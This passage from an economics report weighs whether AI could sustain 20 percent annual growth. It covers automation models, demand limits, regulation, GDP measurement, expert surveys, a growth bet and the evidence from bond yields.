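For 20 percent growth, AI would have to take over roughly 12 percent of all work each year. By mid-2026, it was involved in only about 1.4 percent of work in total. But it might not have to reach the whole economy. In the GATE model, automating 30 percent of tasks can be enough, though Potlogea and Ho find that growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

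Erdil and Besiroglu agree that slow automation could prevent explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would average only 12 percent growth a year. They think 80 years is implausibly long and that automation is likely to take about 30 to 40 years at most. Over 40 years, the same rise would average 26 percent a year.

They also argue that growth would speed up as automation neared completion, because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate. Suppose, for example, that AI makes another 1 percent of today's tasks free each year, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Automation then adds about 2 percent to output in the first year, 4 percent a year when half the tasks remain, and 20 percent a year when a tenth remain. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's view that full automation would eventually bring very fast growth, but it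 also supports Moll and Imas on timing, since growth would take 90 years to reach 20 percent at this pace.

### Who would buy the output?

Workers spend most of what they earn, so if their wages collapsed, firms might be able to produce far more than anyone would buy. Imas examines this possibility in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to the coconut groves until machines take over that work too. The workers then earn nothing and the owners can eat only so much, so most of the machines stand idle.

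The model behind this story treats output as whatever people choose to buy:

GDP = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar of income that people spend)

Baseline spending is what households buy whatever their income, and it rises when prices fall, up to a limit. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. With a labour share of 60 percent, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar. If baseline spending is 38, GDP is therefore 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

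Now AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Average spending out of an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, while cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40. GDP falls by almost half, to 40 ÷ 0.765 = 52.

Imas doesn't apply the model to 20 percent growth, but the same numbers show how much more people would have to want to buy. The last column gives the rise in baseline spending needed for GDP to grow 6.2-fold, as it would in a decade of 20 percent annual growth. The middle row uses the labour share from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

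| Labour share | GDP if baseline spending rises to 40 | Rise in baseline spending needed for 6.2 times the GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 105 | 6.2-fold |
| 45% | 82 | 7.9-fold |
| 5% | 52 | 12.5-fold |

This version of the model leaves out investment, which could turn the owners' savings back into spending. Imas adds it in a second version, where capital is worth three years of output and investment is normally 15 percent of output. After wages collapse, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep GDP at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Without them, GDP falls to about 37.

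But growth of 20 percent would require investment on roughly that scale. The household in Korinek and Suh's model invests 56 percent of output. A rapidly growing economy could therefore use the owners' extra savings to build more machines, as long as firms expected to sell what those machines produced. If firms expected weak sales, they might invest too little, which would itself weaken sales.

Imas doubts that AI would shrink the economy. The change would probably be gradual, giving governments time to respond. A public investment fund could give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska's oil fund does for its residents. People also keep finding new things to want. The real price of artificial light fell about 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not want 40,000 times as much light, so they spent the savings on other things, such as air conditioning and foreign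 travel.

Weaker demand could still slow growth considerably. Imas expects it to push AI-driven growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. Imas also describes a model by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues in which decline happens more slowly. In it, automation lowers wages, so young workers save less, and the next generation inherits less capital.

### Human-made services and free time

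People may also prefer some services because a person provides them. Many parents would want a human teacher for a young child even if a machine taught equally well, and audiences pay to watch people play football. Moll and Imas list such "relational goods" among the things that could make their second assumption false. These services would then take a growing share of spending because of the Baumol effect.

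Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection tends to underestimate AI that could replace people flexibly across a wide range of work. As a rough estimate, the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5 implies that output could still rise 6.2-fold if people reserved services worth 40 percent of today's spending for human workers and everything else became free. This assumes that all the displaced workers and their equipment move into those services. If none of them could move, the reserved services could account for at most 16 percent of today's spending for output to rise as much.

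Some things people buy are hard to multiply even when machines do the work. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, gives travel as an example. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more cars wouldn't get a passenger anywhere faster, and the extra traffic could slow the journey. Much faster travel would require a new kind of vehicle.

Richer people might also choose to work less. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a century. Living standards have risen about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less.

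If the working week fell from 40 to 30 hours over ten years, labour supply would shrink by 2.9 log points a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that would lower growth by the same amount. To still reach 20 percent growth, machines would have to take over 13.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year instead of 11.7 percent. Once machines did everything, shorter hours would hardly affect GDP.

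### Cyberattacks and loss of trust

An attack that stopped the whole economy for two weeks would cost about 4 percent of a year's output. Growth would be higher the following year as firms recovered. To hold growth to 10 percent instead of 20 for a decade, the damage would have to get much larger every year, reaching 58 percent of what the economy could otherwise produce in the tenth year.

Cyber incidents would probably harm growth more by making people afraid to use AI than through direct damage. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a related problem, which is that it is hard to get AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Firms might keep humans in charge of important decisions, and this would then limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth could well fail to happen if people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was about one third.

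By their formula, output could still rise eightfold in that case (0.25^−1.5 = 8). That would sustain 20 percent growth for 11 years, but only if AI took over the other three quarters of tasks within that time.

### Regulation and the cost of replacing what exists

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the automation model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, considers growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely, and much of his case also applies to 20 percent. American incomes are now about 100 times what a person needs to survive. At 20 percent growth a year, incomes would rise 95-fold in 25 years, so one generation would see nearly the same proportional gain as the entire rise from subsistence to current American incomes.

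He also questions the argument that growth could accelerate tenfold because it has done so before. That multiple depends on a guess about ancient growth rates, which may have been almost zero. There is stronger historical evidence that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson agreed that the multiple is uncertain but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent.

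Firms would have to replace equipment very quickly. The move from horses to aeroplanes made stables and coach drivers obsolete, but it took many decades and required airports, supply chains and new skills. Jones expects owners of existing equipment and workers whose skills would lose their value to press governments to stop such changes. Most of the world's people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, where consumption is a fifth to a twentieth of the richest countries' level, or even less. Jones blames bad government for much of this.

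Davidson answered that a lot of growth could come without new infrastructure. AI could give expert medical and business advice, teach, or guide tradespeople through a repair. Where the law required a human professional, AI could do most of the work and the professional could approve it. Places with looser rules would get richer, which would give others a reason to copy them.

Licensing could still limit growth substantially. Education, health care, finance and government make up about 29 percent of US GDP. If rules kept these sectors growing at 2 percent a year, the rest of the economy would have to grow by 27 percent in the first year for total growth to reach 20 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, if everything outside these sectors became free, output could rise 12-fold, provided displaced workers could move into the protected sectors. If licensing kept those workers out, output could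 rise only 3.4-fold, enough for less than seven years of 20 percent growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because AI would offer countries both wealth and military power. They expect regulation to work like controls on nuclear weapons, which have slowed the weapons' spread without stopping it. Better software also lowers the computing power needed to train a given system, so governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce a ban.

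Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England, which tried to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the rules. But these rules restricted exports, while English factories were free to use the machines. Rules against using AI in hospitals or courts would affect growth more directly, and even a five-year delay would matter for growth in the next decade. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation could delay AI's effects, that large data centres make AI easier to control, and that a visible accident could frighten people into acting.

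Physical limits seem less serious to them over a decade or two. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land. If these areas grew in proportion to output, 20 percent annual growth would raise their share to about 9 percent in ten years and almost all of it in 23.

On the difficulty of building quickly, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's growth peaked at about 15 percent a year. Besiroglu also cites catch-up growth in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in *Asterisk*. His opponent there warns that a model becomes less reliable the further people take it from the conditions it was built to explain. Erdil and Besiroglu accept a similar limit to their own conclusions, and they accept that faster growth might end before the rate reached 30 percent.

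The Foundation for American Innovation considers both the review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. That seems fair for the probabilities, which are mostly judgements. A forecaster can also think each objection is unlikely to stop explosive growth on its own and still expect at least one of them to do so.

### What GDP leaves out

AI could also improve people's lives faster than it raised GDP, because GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay for them.

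Suppose a family would have paid a lawyer 500 dollars to write a will, but a free chatbot now does it equally well. The lawyer's fee disappears from GDP. If the family spends the 500 dollars on restaurant meals instead, GDP is about the same as before, even though the family now has both the will and the meals. GDP doesn't include consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it.

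New products also make real GDP hard to measure. Statisticians calculate it by comparing the prices of the same product in two periods, but a new product has no earlier price. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites an estimate that the official US price index for telecoms rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because mobile phones were added late. Overstating price rises in this way makes real growth look slower than it is.

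Existing products also improve. If a laptop costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, statisticians can count part of the improvement as a fall in price. They do this cautiously because they have to decide how much the extra speed is worth. Free time has no price, so GDP would not include the benefit if people used AI to work less.

These omissions have had little effect on measured growth so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. They expect statistical agencies to adapt to AI, partly because GDP revisions usually show no consistent bias in the first estimates. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both the first and revised figures leave out most free services.

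### An industry growing 2,600 percent a year

Korinek and McKelvey, in a Bank of Canada working paper, estimate how much the US AI industry produces. They treat all American data centres and AI laboratories as an island that buys electricity and labour from the rest of the economy. In 2025, the island produced AI services worth 164 billion dollars and spent another 110 billion on computing to develop new models, which counts as investment. After subtracting about 12 billion for electricity and 11 billion for labour, its GDP was 251 billion dollars, about 0.8 percent of US GDP and similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

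In dollars, AI output grew by 145 percent in 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,660 percent. The adjustment for AI services works in three steps:

1. Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price of AI text at each level of performance on benchmark tests. It fell by 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text.
2. Answers became about 2.2 times as long each year. Allowing for this, a dollar bought about 16 times as much useful output.
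3. Spending on the computing behind these services rose 2.4-fold, so their real output rose about 39-fold (2.4 × 16).

The computing used to develop models rose about ninefold on a similar measure. Adding the two parts and subtracting electricity and labour gives the total. In 2023 dollars, AI output in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy, and nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices.

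Official GDP leaves out this growth for several reasons. Much of AI's output goes to other businesses, and GDP counts only final products. If a bank uses AI to check loan applications, GDP rises only if the bank produces more or better services as a result. Statistical agencies also make much smaller adjustments for quality. Their quality-adjusted prices rarely fall by even 20 to 30 percent a year, while Korinek and McKelvey's price for AI services falls by 94 percent.

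Falling prices also make the AI industry's weight in GDP very small. At 2024 prices, the growth of AI output in 2025 would have been worth about 9 percent of US GDP, but at 2025 prices it was worth less than 1 percent. The official method averages the two calculations, which gives about 5 percent. By Korinek and McKelvey's own estimate, AI could have added at most 4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 and 2 points in 2024, and only if every improvement in AI passed directly into final products.

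The real effect was probably far smaller. A model that scores twice as well on a benchmark isn't necessarily twice as useful, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably affect GDP today. They expect that to change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. The price of AI might then depend more on human wages than on the price of last year's models, and fall more slowly. More of the growth in AI output would appear in GDP as a result.

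### AI's effect on US growth so far

The US economy grew at a 4.3 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, the same as a year earlier, after slowing to 2.1 percent in between. One strong quarter is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

Most of AI's visible contribution comes from investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds a much smaller effect on GDP, because many of the servers were imported. GDP counts only domestic production, so imported equipment adds nothing to it directly.

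| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| From technology investment, after imports | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| From consumer spending | 0.4 points | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

Carpinelli and colleagues attribute around 20 percent of growth over the three quarters to technology investment, though the figures in the table imply about 15 percent. Both percentages count investment in ordinary computers and software as well as AI.

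Spending has since grown much faster. The five largest investors are on course to spend 374 billion dollars more in 2026 than in 2025, equal to about 1.2 percent of US GDP. If half of that pays for imports, the increase would add around 0.6 percentage points to growth. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money goes to data centres in other countries.

AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as AI investment does. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI servers costs about 4.5 million dollars to install, including its share of the building, and rents for 6.6 to 10.1 million a year. Those rents depend on demand staying high enough to keep the servers busy.

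Higher productivity in the businesses that use AI is much harder to find. An article in the IMF's magazine (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution, because it counts huge investments, and understates its wider benefits. Korinek and McKelvey found in May 2026 that US productivity figures had barely risen. That month, Bank of America estimated AI's overall effect so far at 0.1 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The bank thinks the productivity gain could eventually reach about 1 percent.

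## How likely do economists, forecasters and markets think such growth is?

Almost nobody has published a probability for ten years of 20 percent annual growth. Surveys, bets and bond prices provide evidence on related questions, such as average growth over five years or the fastest single year before 2034. All of this evidence needs some adjustment before it can be used to estimate the chance of a decade at 20 percent.

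### Forecasts if AI progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. It is a working paper by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished.

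Participants first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles nearly all jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

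The table shows median forecasts for average annual US growth, with company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". The typical member of each group sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will exceed the figure in the last column.

| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI | One-in-ten chance, 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
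| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

A median forecast may not reflect a small chance of very fast growth. An economist who saw a 14 percent chance of 20 percent growth, and expected 2.5 percent otherwise, would still report a median of about 2.5 percent. But for 2025 to 2029, the typical economist sees only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 4 percent, which is too low to be consistent with a 14 percent chance of 20 percent growth.

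Karger and colleagues fit a bell curve to each person's growth forecasts. Fitting one to the AI experts' figures for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, gives a probability of about one in a million that growth averages 20 percent over five years. That figure is far too low to take literally, because a bell curve makes extreme outcomes very rare and each person gave only three points on it. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but the study caps forecasts at 10 percent when it pools them, so a forecast of 30 percent counts the same as a forecast of 10 percent in the combined results.

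In the rapid scenario, robots can work in any factory and cost no more than a human worker, which is close to what Binder assumes in the industrial model that produces growth above 20 percent. Yet economists expect total factor productivity in this scenario to grow by only 2.5 percent a year two decades later, about a quarter of what 20 percent growth needs. They expect this even though they think generative AI will assist in 62 percent of working hours by 2050.

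In their written answers, economists mostly cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of chips and energy, and political unrest. Karger and colleagues suggest that some participants may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions.

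### What the disagreement is about

Forecasters may disagree about how AI will develop or about what effects a given level of AI would have. Karger and colleagues estimate how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the total variation in economists' forecasts for 2025 to 2029.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
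| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about future AI itself, and each person's own uncertainty is much larger than either disagreement. This contradicts Cunningham, who compared published forecasts and concluded that people disagree mainly about future AI.

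The survey probably understates disagreement about AI. For this calculation, Karger and colleagues merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress counts as agreeing with one who expects moderate progress. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one participant might imagine AI slightly better than people while another imagines AI that redesigns whole industries. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but think it had little effect, because the participants' written answers describe fairly similar AI.

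### Later surveys

The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In February 2026, its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the participants above did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same.

A later round ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. Multiplying that chance by the economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about a one-in-70 chance that rapid progress occurs and growth reaches 10 percent. The overall chance of such growth should be somewhat higher, since AI could also reach the rapid scenario's level after 2030.

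The median expert expects developing countries to grow by about 6 percent in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 11 percent. Amodei's original hope of 20 percent growth was for these countries. Some panel members instead expect slow growth there, because robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and manufacturing is how poor countries have usually caught up.

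Other survey questions are vaguer. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* asked 94 economists about the next ten years, and 54 percent expected AI to bring significant growth gains to many or nearly all of the G20 economies (冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). "Significant" could mean half a percentage point a year. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue and most often forecast that the next recession will start in 2029 or later. They think its most likely cause is a collapse in AI spending.

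In August 2026, Anthropic and the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will need to find jobs. The survey didn't ask about growth, so Anthropic ran the answers through Korinek and colleagues' model of the economy. The typical answers imply that GDP will be 10 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. About 10 percent of respondents hold views that match the extreme scenario, in which annual growth reaches 15 percent.

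If that 10 percent gain builds up between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, it adds about 2.7 points a year, which puts total growth near 5 percent. Members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4 percent when asked directly. These were different people at different times, but the gap suggests that the form of the question matters a lot. Few people can work out what their views on AI imply for GDP, and a model's estimate depends on its assumptions. The 10 percent figure for extreme growth counts people and doesn't measure how sure they are, so it doesn't imply a 10 percent chance of such growth.

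### Fourteen published forecasts

Cunningham collected 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Several come from large institutions, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Another is by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The table shows ten of the 14.

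| Forecast | Extra growth a year | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Firms use it for under 5% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | It affects 10 to 15% of GDP within two decades |
| IMF (Europe) | 0.2 points | Acemoglu's method, over five years |
| ECB (euro area) | 0.3 points | Acemoglu's method, with more detailed task data |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7–1.3 points | Gains up to the size of electricity's in the 1920s |
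| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | It could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| BIS | 2.5 points | Productivity gains taken from earlier forecasts |
| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 points | Desk workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 points | Machines can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 points | AI can do every task once it has enough computing power |

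The last two figures are total growth rates, so the extra growth is a few points lower. They are also the only two of the 14 forecasts that assume general AI able to do all work. The other 12 assume wider use of systems much like today's. No forecast falls between 2.8 and 18 points, so an average of all 14 would not represent any of them.

Many of the low forecasts also share inputs. The IMF and the ECB both use Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton uses the same estimate that 23 percent of suitable tasks will be profitable to automate. The BIS took its productivity gain from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and colleagues, who had themselves cited Goldman Sachs. If the 23 percent figure is too low, as falling AI prices suggest, several forecasts that rely on it are too low as well.

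### A simulation between the extremes

Sytsma's (2025) RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace any worker or researcher. Sytsma ran the simulation 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Growth averages 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The median in Agent World is lower, at 4.6 percent, because a few runs with very high growth pull up the average. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World.

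Computing power is the main reason Agent World's average is not higher, even though AI can do everything in its economy. The number of AI workers depends on how much computing the economy has and how many workers each unit can run. Sytsma lets the economy invest between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP in computing, and assumes that hardware prices fall by 15 percent a year until they reach 1 percent of their 2025 level. The five largest AI investors are spending the equivalent of 2.4 percent of US GDP this year, so the bottom of the investment range looks out of date.

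Growth near 20 percent appears in some runs, mostly after 2040. By 2045, annual growth is at least 15 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World when AI makes up more than 90 percent of the research workforce, but the benefit is marginal when AI makes up 10 to 50 percent.

Sytsma describes Agent World as an upper bound on the benefits. The simulation assumes that AI is safe and reliable, that governments and voters don't obstruct it, and that workers and companies adjust without cost, and it doesn't model energy supply directly. But the bound applies only within the ranges Sytsma chose, and computing cheaper than those ranges allow would raise growth further.

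### A bet at four to one

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet 60,000 dollars that US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho bet 240,000 dollars that it won't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms.

The test compares each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The stakes rise with inflation. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

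The fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but neither has to say by how much. Only five people made the bet, so the odds weren't set by a market in which others could bet until the odds settled.

Money would probably also be worth less to the winners in a boom. If fast growth had made everyone twice as rich by the time the bet paid out, an extra dollar might be worth half as much to them. The fast-growth side would then break even only at a probability of 60 ÷ (60 + 120), or 33 percent. This also makes the bet more attractive to Moll and Ho, who would lose money only when they could easily spare it. MacAskill might value his winnings just as much in a boom, however, because they would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

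The bet is also weak evidence about sustained growth. A single year of fast enough growth would win it, and the United States grew fast enough in both 1941 and 1942. But growth of 14 percent per person every year would lose, even though it would multiply incomes 3.7-fold in a decade. A boom that began in 2034 would come too late. If US output grew by 20 percent a year before then, the fast-growth side would win easily, since the population grows by only about 0.5 percent a year.

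Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll, though it treats both sides as sincere. The essay by Moll and Imas implies that the fast-growth side's chance of winning is well below 20 percent.

### Interest rates as evidence

Bond markets involve far more money than any bet. If people knew that their incomes would rise sixfold in ten years, few would save and many would borrow to spend some of that income early. Companies would also want to borrow, to build the machines. Lenders could then charge much more, so expected growth should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation).

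Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply this idea to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They add that fear of extinction should raise rates too, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon. The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + dislike of uneven consumption × growth of consumption per person

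Suppose impatience is 1 percent and the dislike of uneven consumption is 1. Ordinary growth of 1.5 percent per person then gives an interest rate of 2.5 percent. Growth of 20 percent is 18.2 log points, or 17.7 per person after subtracting population growth, so the interest rate would be 18.7 percent. If the dislike of uneven consumption is 2, the rate with 20 percent growth is 36.4 percent.

In 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2 percent a year above inflation over ten years and 2.5 percent over thirty. Even if yields had doubled since then, they would be far below the rates expected with 20 percent growth.

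A thirty-year bond also covers many ordinary years, so its yield would rise less. If growth of 20 percent started in five years, lasted for ten, and then returned to normal, the boom would add 16.2 points in each of those ten years, or 162 points in total. If everyone were certain of this, the bond's yield would rise by 162 ÷ 30 = 5.4 points, to about 8 percent.

If investors thought the boom was merely possible, the yield would rise much less than in proportion. This follows from the same theory, with p as the probability of the boom and d as the dislike of uneven consumption:

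rise in yield = −ln(1 − p + p × e^(−1.62 × d)) ÷ 30

| Chance of the boom | Rise in thirty-year yield, d = 1 | Rise in thirty-year yield, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 100% | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |

A bond is most valuable to its owner in futures without a boom, when money is scarcer. Investors therefore buy it mainly with those futures in mind, so a modest chance of a boom hardly affects the price. A one-in-five chance would add 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points to the yield. A change that small would be very hard to detect, given that thirty-year real yields rose by more than 2 points between the start of 2022 and the end of 2023, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

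Other risks could keep expected growth from showing up in interest rates at all. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, everyone else might keep saving as usual during the boom. Investors may also not have considered 20 percent growth, although anyone who expects it could profit by betting against long-term bonds.

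Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't think such a boom is likely soon, but they reveal little about whether investors put its chance at 1 percent or 15 percent. Share prices suggest more optimism, at least if Wachter and Wachter are right that these prices imply long-run growth of 6.8 percent.

### How past forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth are too recent to check against results. In 2017, the consultancy Accenture predicted that AI could raise Singapore's growth from 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year by 2035 (Lee 2026, *Artificial intelligence could double Singapore’s annual growth rate by 2035*). That date is still nine years away, and the forecast predates today's language models, so it might prove correct mostly for reasons Accenture did not anticipate.

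Forecasts about AI itself have often been too cautious. According to Cunningham, Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that US investment in AI might approach 1 percent of GDP by 2030. The five largest investors passed that level years early, even allowing for the money they spend abroad. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the estimate was 2060.

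Forecasts of sudden growth have done worse so far. With its default settings, the GATE model predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which is a month away, though its developers never believed that figure. Investment and AI's abilities have grown faster than most people expected, while productivity has barely changed. This fits the economists' view that adoption takes decades, but it would also fit a boom that hasn't started yet, because in most models the largest gains come after AI has taken over a large share of the work.

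Economists don't have a good record of predicting turning points either. Few foresaw the slowdown of the 1970s. Forecasts that stay close to the recent average are usually right, but they will miss any real break from it.

### Why small errors become large ones

Suppose each of the four inputs in Acemoglu's formula could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 2.3, but if they all point the same way, it is off by a factor of 5. The errors often do point the same way, because people who expect AI to do more tasks usually also expect firms to adopt it faster and save more money with it.

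Sytsma's simulation has much wider ranges. The number of AI workers that a unit of computing can run varies 1,000-fold, the share of GDP invested in computing 33-fold, and the work each AI worker does tenfold. Together, these ranges let the amount of AI labour vary about 330,000-fold for an economy of a given size. The average growth rate from such a simulation depends heavily on how often it draws several high values at once.

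Small changes in some inputs to Sytsma's model have large effects on its results. One input sets how much harder research becomes as knowledge grows. It starts at 0.45, and Sytsma lets it rise or fall by up to 0.03 as AI takes over research. A change of 0.01 can alter Agent World's growth advantage by 1 to 3 percentage points a year.
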